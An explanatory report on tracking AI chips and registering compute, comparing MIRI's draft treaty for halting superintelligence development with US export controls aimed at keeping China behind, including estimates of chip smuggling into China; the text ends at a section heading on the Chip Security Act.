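# Chip tracking and compute registries in plans to halt AI development and plans to win the AI race

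## AI chips, training compute and export controls

AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic behind large AI models. The best known are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell lines, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), one company in Taiwan makes almost all of them. Every leading chatbot and image generator runs on them.

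That concentration is one reason governments look to chips when they want to influence who builds advanced AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for governing computing power ("compute") rather than data, algorithms or finished models. Compute is detectable because large projects need buildings and a lot of electricity. Sellers can also withhold it, and it can be counted.

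People who want to halt AI development and people who want to win the AI race have both proposed tracking AI chips after they leave the factory. Supporters of a verified international halt want states to agree that nobody, themselves included, will build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. No government is likely to take a rival's word on this, so each needs a way to check the others. One scheme that Ansari surveys, by Ramiah and colleagues, is a "Global Compute Pause Button" with chip registries and caps on computation.

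The other aim is a lasting United States lead over China. Under this plan, AI development continues, and the US government uses its hold on the chip industry to keep China's supply of compute behind its own. These controls bind the rival, whereas a halt would bind every party to it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes US policy since 2018 roughly as an effort to sustain the country's lead in advanced chips and AI and to slow China's development of competing capabilities.

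### Training, inference and FLOP

Training is the process that produces a model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) divides it into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns in a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question.

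The same AI chips can be used to train models and to run them. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produced its models, which are the runs that matter to a regulator. A data center full of AI chips is therefore weak evidence that anyone there is training a new frontier model.

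The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it takes. Each operation is one FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that this total is currently the best metric for picking out the general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention, because it correlates with capability and risk. The European Union already attaches duties to models above 10^25 FLOP. The count is a simple product:

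training FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach, since they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. An Nvidia H100, the standard reference chip, peaks at about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 of them for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at an assumed utilisation of 40%:

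10,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s, or about 8,000 running for a year. Training on 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes about twice as fast, would halve the number of chips needed in either case if utilisation stayed the same.

These numbers are small compared with the world's stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that chips equal to about 16 million H100s were in operation at the end of 2025, so the 90-day run would occupy 0.2% of them. The run would still be substantial. Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with no more than 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) interpreted this disclosure as bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute.

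### Two units for counting chips

Some chip models are several times as fast as others, so analysts convert chip counts into a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses H100-equivalents, which it calculates by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

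US law measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For an H100, that is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from looking twice as powerful when its maker quotes the 8-bit speed instead of the 16-bit speed. The definition appears in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls.

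The strictest class of export control applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, less than a third of an H100's. It also applies to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they have at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of die, which covers small chips that a buyer could combine.

Both units are calculated from a chip's specification sheet, and real performance can differ. For example, the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, scores low on either unit because Nvidia cut its processing cores, but its fast memory makes it useful for inference (running finished models).

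Nobody has an exact count of the world's AI chips in any unit. Epoch AI works from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, because chip companies do not consistently disclose sales. The top of most of its ranges is about twice the bottom. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of compute capacity at 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, chips sold in the last two years make up the large majority of the stock, and older chips, which are the hardest to trace, matter less each year.

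### From design file to data center

An AI chip begins as a set of files that describe its physical layout. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD spend a year or longer designing a leading chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The designer sends the files to a fabricator, usually TSMC of Taiwan, which builds the circuits on silicon wafers 30 centimetres across. Each wafer yields many dies, the small rectangles that do the computing. Ordinary memory can't supply data fast enough for a die, so a packaging plant mounts the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The package then goes onto a board, and a server builder puts several boards into a machine with ordinary processors, networking and cooling.

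The chips then reach customers by several routes, which Avellar and Grunewald (2026) traced for Nvidia in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders, and the rest through distributors. Distributors usually sell through resellers rather than to the final customer. There are few major distributors but many resellers, which are mostly small and spread around the world.

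Each step leaves paper behind it:

| Step | Typical firms | Records that arise |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Datasheet with speed and die area |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC, packaging companies | Designer's details, which the fabricator reports to BIS; transistor counts |
| Server building | Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, HPE | Serial numbers, purchase orders, invoices |
| Export | Exporter or its freight agent | Licence, end-use statement, electronic export filing and its number, air waybill or bill of lading |
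| Distribution and resale | TD Synnex, Ingram Micro, many small resellers | Invoices, carrier tracking data, warehouse receipts |
| Data center | Cloud companies and other owners | Inventory logs, rack maps, customers' billing records |

Records are best near the top of the supply chain, where there are few firms to watch. A 2025 BIS rule makes use of this by requiring fabricators to presume that any advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip. An approved designer can rebut the presumption by attesting to the chip's performance, or a packager can do so by attesting that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

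Records are sparser further down the supply chain. BIS has the quantities and end users that exporters declared, but these figures cover past shipments and do not show which chips a building holds today. Its general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs, though a class of pre-approved data centers must keep such logs and report twice a year. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion, though they may not ignore warning signs. Documents can also be false, and Avellar and Grunewald rate paper checks as low in effectiveness and useful mainly against unsophisticated evaders.

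Export records leave a larger gap in any worldwide count of chips, because they cover only those that cross a border or change hands abroad. A chip that goes into service in Texas needs no export licence, but a halt would still have to account for it.

### How US chip export controls work

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology to certain places or users. After the first sale, the requirement still applies to re-export to a third country and transfer to someone else within the same country, and foreign resellers are liable too. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can also apply to goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology, so a US agency can regulate chips made in Taiwan.

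BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It maintains the list of controlled goods and a separate Entity List of firms that need special permission, decides on licence applications together with other agencies, carries out inspections, and imposes fines. The Justice Department brings criminal cases. How strict the controls are depends heavily on the policy for reviewing applications, which can change while the list stays the same. A "presumption of denial" is close to a ban, while under "case-by-case review" an application may still be approved.

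Before 2022, US export controls on chips mostly targeted named companies, especially Huawei. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), instead restricted exports to China of advanced chips and goods for supercomputers. BIS's stated reasons were military modernisation and surveillance, though a year later it also cited the 2018 Act for the view that national security requires American technological leadership. Nvidia could no longer sell its A100 and H100 to China, so it made the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those chips too, using simpler thresholds based on TPP and density. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new thresholds. In December 2024, BIS added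 high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

US policy has since shifted back and forth. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries, and the Trump administration abandoned it in May. That August BIS approved H20 sales to China on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 a rule in the Federal Register (2026) loosened controls further by allowing case-by-case review for chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful version of the H100. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers, so exporters must now count domestic sales too. BIS tightened controls in November 2026, extending licensing to five more countries and to data centers that rent significant compute to Chinese companies, according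 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The export controls have always depended on someone being able to tell where a chip goes after it is sold and what its user does with it, but Ansari points out that they provide no way to find out.

### Four questions for a tracking system

"Tracking" chips can mean finding out which chips exist, where they are, who uses them, or what they are used for. Knowing one of these can leave the others unknown. For example, factory and sales records can establish that a rack of H100s in Malaysia exists and who bought it, and an inspector can confirm that it is in the declared building. But the owner may still be renting it over the internet to a firm in another country, and that firm may be training a new model or serving an old one.

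The question of which chips exist comes first because the other questions depend on it. Inspectors need a list of the chips that belong in a building before they can confirm that the right ones are there. Export enforcement has traditionally focused on where chips are, since diversion (the movement of chips to a forbidden place or user) often begins with a false address.

The company that owns an AI chip is often not the one using it. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI compute in its data at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. A register of owners would therefore list the chips behind a large part of the world's frontier AI development under the names of cloud companies, not the developers using them.

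The purpose of a computation is the hardest of the four to establish from outside, because training and inference can run on the same machines in the same week. Export officials can accept a customer's declaration after checking that it fits the customer's line of business. A state that has given up its own frontier training on condition that others do the same would want better evidence, but Ansari finds that the hardware methods most needed to provide it, such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of what a training run did, are the least mature.

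## What a ban on superintelligence needs from chip tracking

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that favours a halt, has worked out in some detail how states that agreed to one could track each other's AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues describe the numbers in the draft as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 uses the same numbers.

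The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would be the first two members of its Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. A staff called the Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers and coordinate inspections, and either country could veto its decisions.

### Limits on training

Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must first report the code, the data and the expected FLOP to the Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then approve the run in writing, and the run may use only techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

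A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Developers have already released the weights (learned numbers) of many powerful models, so a treaty could not stop people from running those models, but it could make large improvements to them illegal.

AI developers already exceed these limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as the ban allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, and because better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computation.

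### Why the line is 16 chips

Inspectors couldn't watch every graphics card in the world, so the draft focuses on covered chip clusters, which it defines as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips belong to one set if they share a site, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on a job together. Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building are a covered cluster, but two are not, because 16 H100s only equal the threshold.

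The number fits the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's speed, and reach 50% utilisation:

16 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that speed, 16 H100s would reach the three limits after these times:

| Limit | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10^22 | 7.3 days |
| Ban on further training of older models | 10^23 | 73 days |
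| Ban on all training | 10^24 | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues accept that somebody with 16 undeclared H100s could enter the monitored range in about a week, since they think training on that scale poses little risk. A banned run from scratch would take two years, and they rely on that to discourage it. The limit on improving older models is less protected, because a cluster just small enough to escape the register could break it in ten weeks, which is a manageable time for a secret project.

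Cost and detection also shaped the choice of a 16-H100 threshold. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals can afford, though MIRI compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A lower threshold would formally cover more evaders, but clusters of fewer than 100 chips are already hard to find.

An evader might instead train one model across many small clusters. Article V forbids owners to split a cluster to escape the rules, and Article VIII restricts research into training methods that would make such splitting practical. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests also capping the memory of undeclared clusters and having internet providers search for the traffic that such a run would produce. Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, concedes that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

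### Declared facilities and a register

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must locate every covered cluster on its territory and move it into a facility it has declared to the Technical Body. By the same date, it must submit a register listing the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It must then update the register at least every 90 days.

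Any transfer of AI chips, even within one country, requires 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval, and inspectors may watch the move. Broken chips count as working until the Technical Body certifies their destruction. Otherwise an owner could write chips off, repair them and install them elsewhere.

Owners would keep their chips. A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where it is, once inspectors had added cameras and other security equipment. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move them to shared, secure sites and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. There have to be few enough sites for inspectors to cover, and the draft suggests a team should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport.

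Such a register would cover the domestic chips that export records miss, but not chips in sets of 16 or fewer. States only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of those. Scher and colleagues considered registering every powerful chip but decided against it because they expect few chips to be left over once owners have declared their clusters.

### Finding the chips that already exist

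Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips is not enough, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. World capacity is growing so quickly that today's chips will soon be a small share of the total, but they could still be used to break a ban. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would be less than 0.1% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, yet it could complete a banned training run in 1.2 days.

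They also doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, because some owners would refuse and the US and Chinese governments would each suspect the other of not declaring all its chips. Software could not replace a physical search either. Current chips do not report their location, and an owner who wanted to hide one could decline the update that added this feature.

The number of missing chips is uncertain but probably large. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI data that links 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, but that about a million would stay missing. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

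An appendix to the draft sets out a schedule for the search, starting with the largest clusters:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to a banned run (10^24 FLOP) | Deadline | Methods rated very useful to domestic authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Owners' reports, sales records, inspections, satellite and aerial images, interviews |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | The same |
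| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Owners' reports, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Owners' reports, inspections, interviews, payments for handing chips over, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Owners' reports, payments, sting operations, black-market monitoring |

For listed sizes of 10,000 chips or fewer, the deadlines roughly match the time a cluster of that size would need to finish a banned run. A cluster between two listed sizes could finish long before its deadline. For example, 9,000 H100s could finish in less than a day and a half, but the authorities would have until day 10 to find them.

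To limit this risk, Scher and colleagues want states to start searching before the agreement takes effect, and to have located the clusters above 1,000 by then. On the first day, inspectors would go to the major data centers to stop anyone from removing chips, while aircraft watched from above. A few large facilities hold most of the world's AI chips, so this would secure most of the computing power long before the search ended.

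Article V of the treaty gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but the schedule in the appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100. Owners are supposed to report all of them by day 100, so the remaining time is for finding unreported ones. A state could therefore submit an incomplete register on time and in good faith.

The methods for finding a data center depend on its size because small ones look like ordinary buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need rows of cooling towers that look out of place beside such a small building. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. They cite a test in which software searching satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller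 ones, although four is a very small sample.

Those results are for data centers that nobody had tried to hide. When a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a secret facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. Foreign verifiers also have fewer tools than the local police, since they cannot run sting operations in another country and can interview only a limited number of people there. Scher and colleagues would have them rely more on sales records, black-market intelligence and whistleblowers, reasoning that even a classified project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

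### Tracking new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies make them. Under Article VI, monitoring starts with the production of high-bandwidth memory and logic dies and continues through packaging, testing and server assembly until the chip is in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips. This would apply to China's own chip industry as much as to TSMC.

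Sales of chips between members would normally get approval. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing more. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

The Council may also cap the number of AI chips that the world makes each year. Even if inspectors knew the location of every chip, a larger stock would allow a faster breakout (a dash to build forbidden AI before others can stop it). *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for a pause between two rival countries. As compute grows during the pause, a country that cheats in secret needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, and its rival has less time to respond. In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. Verified safety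 research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the shrinking time to respond is a good reason to cap production.

### Checks on use and surprise inspections

Article VII requires states to accept continuous checks on how chips in declared facilities are used. Inspectors could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the jobs an operator has declared. If the Technical Body decides these checks are not good enough, the operator has to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

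Much of this effort serves to keep existing AI services running. A coalition willing to shut down every AI chip would not need to tell one kind of computation from another. Scher and colleagues want to preserve the benefits of current models and hope legal access to chips will give countries a reason to join.

The arrangement depends on stopping before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous to run. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If such a model could automate AI research or help build weapons, someone could run it on a cluster far too small for the register. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that monitoring would become harder, perhaps impossible, the longer capabilities kept advancing.

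Article X covers undeclared sites through challenge inspections modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member with credible information can request one. If the Executive Council agrees, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, foreign officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

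Twenty visits would cover only a small fraction of the world's data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors would need good intelligence to choose the right buildings.

A greater weakness is that the Council decides by consensus. As long as the United States and China are its only members, either can block an inspection on its own soil. The host country must also approve the inspectors. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, let a majority of a 15-member council decide, so no single country could have blocked an inspection. The two powers may find the newer rule easier to accept, but it is weakest against what worries each of them most, a secret project run by the other.

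Scher and colleagues partly compensate with independent sources of information. Both countries would keep using their own satellites and intelligence services, and the Technical Body would have to share everything it learned with them. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A veto would also look suspicious, and a country that already had credible evidence of a violation could act on it under another article.

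### Limits on research

Chip tracking controls only one input to AI progress. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability, by a factor of about three each year according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after the second to give the same protection. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year, and at the top of that range a single chip would be too many within a year.

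This is why Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work that would undermine chip tracking, such as developing better AI chips or new ways to make them. A more efficient chip does the same work with less electricity, which makes a secret data center harder to spot. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

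*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats restrictions on research as the agreement's second main part, alongside the chip controls. Governments would check compliance through interviews, employment records and auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, but they say a small group working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

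### Countries that stay outside

A common objection to a ban is that countries outside the agreement would keep trying to build superintelligence. Members would give up their lead, and the least cautious developers would overtake them. Governments that expected this might never sign.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has published a reply to this objection that relies mainly on export controls. Members could not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members without special approval, which the Technical Body would normally refuse. MIRI argues that if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art chips. Chips that non-members already had would wear out or become obsolete.

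Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, but under the same monitoring as everyone else. The research rules would also apply to members' citizens and companies abroad, so an American lab could not legally fund or staff a banned project in a non-member country. MIRI also proposes incentives to join, including access to the coalition's computing clusters and help with costs for poorer countries. A country that kept pursuing superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and as a last resort the seizure or destruction of its hardware.

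This is a good answer for countries with few chips but a weaker one for those that already have thousands, because 1,000 H100s can exceed the training ban's compute limit in 12 days and would keep working for years after a cutoff. MIRI considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join, and accepts that a pause without global coverage cannot eliminate the risk. Barnett thinks that pressure or the threat of force could deal with a few holdouts, but that enough untracked hardware in those countries would make the plan unworkable. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, so each year of unrestricted sales makes the task harder.

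### How other halt proposals differ

Other plans for a halt set different limits, which largely determine how much tracking they need. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the same ban at 10^24 FLOP and an even lower threshold for regulation, 10^21 FLOP. But it would have states report only "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, without defining how large, and it leaves the rules for inspections to later negotiations. At the speeds assumed above, a single H100 could perform 10^21 FLOP in 12 days, so a register of large sites would miss many of the runs the treaty is meant to regulate.

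*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) puts more of the enforcement into the chip. Its "pause button" would give each chip a budget of operations. Once the chip had used them up, it would stop or slow down until an authority issued a new licence. The plan combines this with a worldwide registry of chip production and sales, a record of who holds each chip afterwards, and identity checks on cloud customers. Licensing could limit a chip even if nobody knew where it was, but it would not work on older chips that lack the necessary firmware or hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten also found no measures in the plan for detecting hidden data centers.

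Two other plans in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison allow much larger training runs. They are *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Both also limit the speed of clusters, which can be converted into H100s:

| Proposal | Oversight begins (FLOP) | Ban begins (FLOP) | Smallest cluster under oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | More than 16 H100s |
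| Miotti | 10^21 | 10^24 | No number given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 | No number given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 | About 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | About 1,000 H100s |

A higher compute threshold for the ban makes illegal training runs much easier to find. Even with 10,000 H100s, a developer would need about three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so inspectors could concentrate on facilities that satellites can find. But a higher threshold would also let licensed developers keep training much larger models than MIRI's limit allows. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. MIRI's limit would have prohibited all of them, whereas the other two plans could license runs of that size, up to 10^27 FLOP.

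## What a United States lead over China needs from chip tracking

Supporters of a lasting American lead believe that Chinese AI developers are short of chips and that export controls keep them short. A restricted chip that reaches China through a false address therefore weakens the policy. The White House made this case in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which treats denying advanced compute to foreign adversaries as a matter of national security. The plan recommends exploring location verification on AI chips so that officials can tell whether the chips have ended up in a country of concern.

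The same plan calls for exporting American AI technology, including chips, to any country willing to join an American-led alliance. Almost everyone in this camp wants to stop smuggling, but they disagree about how many chips the United States should sell and to whom.

### Why the policy targets compute

The argument only works if China can't easily replace the chips it is denied. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives two reasons to think it can't. US controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for Chinese factories to produce chips at the scale frontier AI needs. The software for Chinese chips is also buggier and less well documented than CUDA, Nvidia's equivalent. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. They could still train models on Chinese chips at a higher cost, so the controls can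 slow them but probably can't stop them.

Members of Congress often put the case in terms of winning and losing. While questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026). He then listed the ways around the controls that worried the committee: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access to chips abroad.

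Some supporters of the controls are much less enthusiastic about the race. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the same hearing that she wants to rein in "unlimited development" of AI. She also said she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concluded in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) that smuggling was probably widespread enough to significantly undermine export controls.

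Because a lead is relative, it can survive more missing chips than a halt can. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could break MIRI's proposed training ban in little more than a day, but it would add only about 0.5% to China's compute at the end of 2025, if the estimates below are right. An American tracking system could therefore miss many small shipments and still preserve the lead, as long as it caught the large ones.

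A tracking system meant to keep the United States ahead of China could leave out most of what a halt requires. Chips in American data centers would not need to be registered, and nobody would have to check whether a lawful owner was training a new model or running an old one. US officials mainly need to know whether an exported chip has gone to China and whether a Chinese company is using it from abroad.

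### How many chips reach China illegally

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so all the estimates extrapolate from court cases, press investigations and black-market listings. The most detailed is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which compares its results with those of CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk also published *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which argues that the US government needs identity checks on customers to see how China gets around the controls. Each range in the table is a 90% confidence interval:

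| Estimate | Period | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

A claim that smugglers moved "over 450,000 chips" in 2024 and 2025 could match two of these numbers. Epoch AI's 466,000 is a count of physical chips, while ChinaTalk's 452,000 is in H100-equivalents and corresponds to far fewer chips. The unit matters when quoting the figure, since Epoch AI's estimate is over 40% higher in H100-equivalents than in chips.

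Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. For the first, it added up the diversion alleged in indictments and investigative journalism, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

The result depends heavily on the detection rate. If investigators have found 80% of the smuggled chips, the real total is 1.25 times what they found, but if they have found 10%, it is ten times as much. Epoch AI assumes a central rate of about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

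The second route multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Much of this second method comes from CNAS (2025), which searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Listings that gave a stock figure averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. That implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

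The two routes give similar answers, which is somewhat reassuring, but they are not fully independent because several cases count as evidence for both. Epoch AI also notes that averaging the two routes' results narrows the final range. ChinaTalk's estimate builds on CNAS's, so the agreement between the three organisations is weaker evidence than it looks.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling. If the servers cost as much per chip as those in the Super Micro case described below, the gap would represent about 100,000 chips shipped through one country.

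### Two cases behind most of the evidence

Two companies account for almost 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In the first case, US prosecutors accused several people who worked for the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The indictment traces $510 million of it to China, though Epoch AI thinks other passages imply that at least half of the hardware went there.

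The second company is Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm that rents chips to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes an audit that Nvidia carried out in late 2025 at the US government's request. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them and couldn't find the other 50,000.

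Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it did not say how many chips were in them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If none of its chips went to China, the total in Epoch AI's list of allegations would fall by about 40%. About a year after the audit, outsiders still can't tell where 50,000 chips are. A working location check could have resolved this much sooner.

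Other reports suggest that the estimates could be too low. According to Grunewald, two people told The Information that a former Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be about half of Epoch AI's two-year total, though some of those chips may be the same ones Megaspeed bought.

Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This is fair as a description of world supply, since Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is about 3% of all AI compute. But the policy is about China's share, and the same chips would make up about a third of China's compute, or between about a fifth and more than half across the range of the estimate. By the December hearing, Huang had conceded that smuggling was happening,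 telling Scott that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

None of these estimates include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. A location check would not detect rented chips, because they are where their owner says they are.

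### What the Chip Security Act would require

Export controls rely mostly on checks at the first sale, and smugglers have learned to make that sale look normal. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a common pattern in which a front company buys the hardware from a US supplier, the paperwork names a customer who never receives it, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends it on to China. Prosecutors have charged eleven people in the four cases, and two have pleaded guilty.

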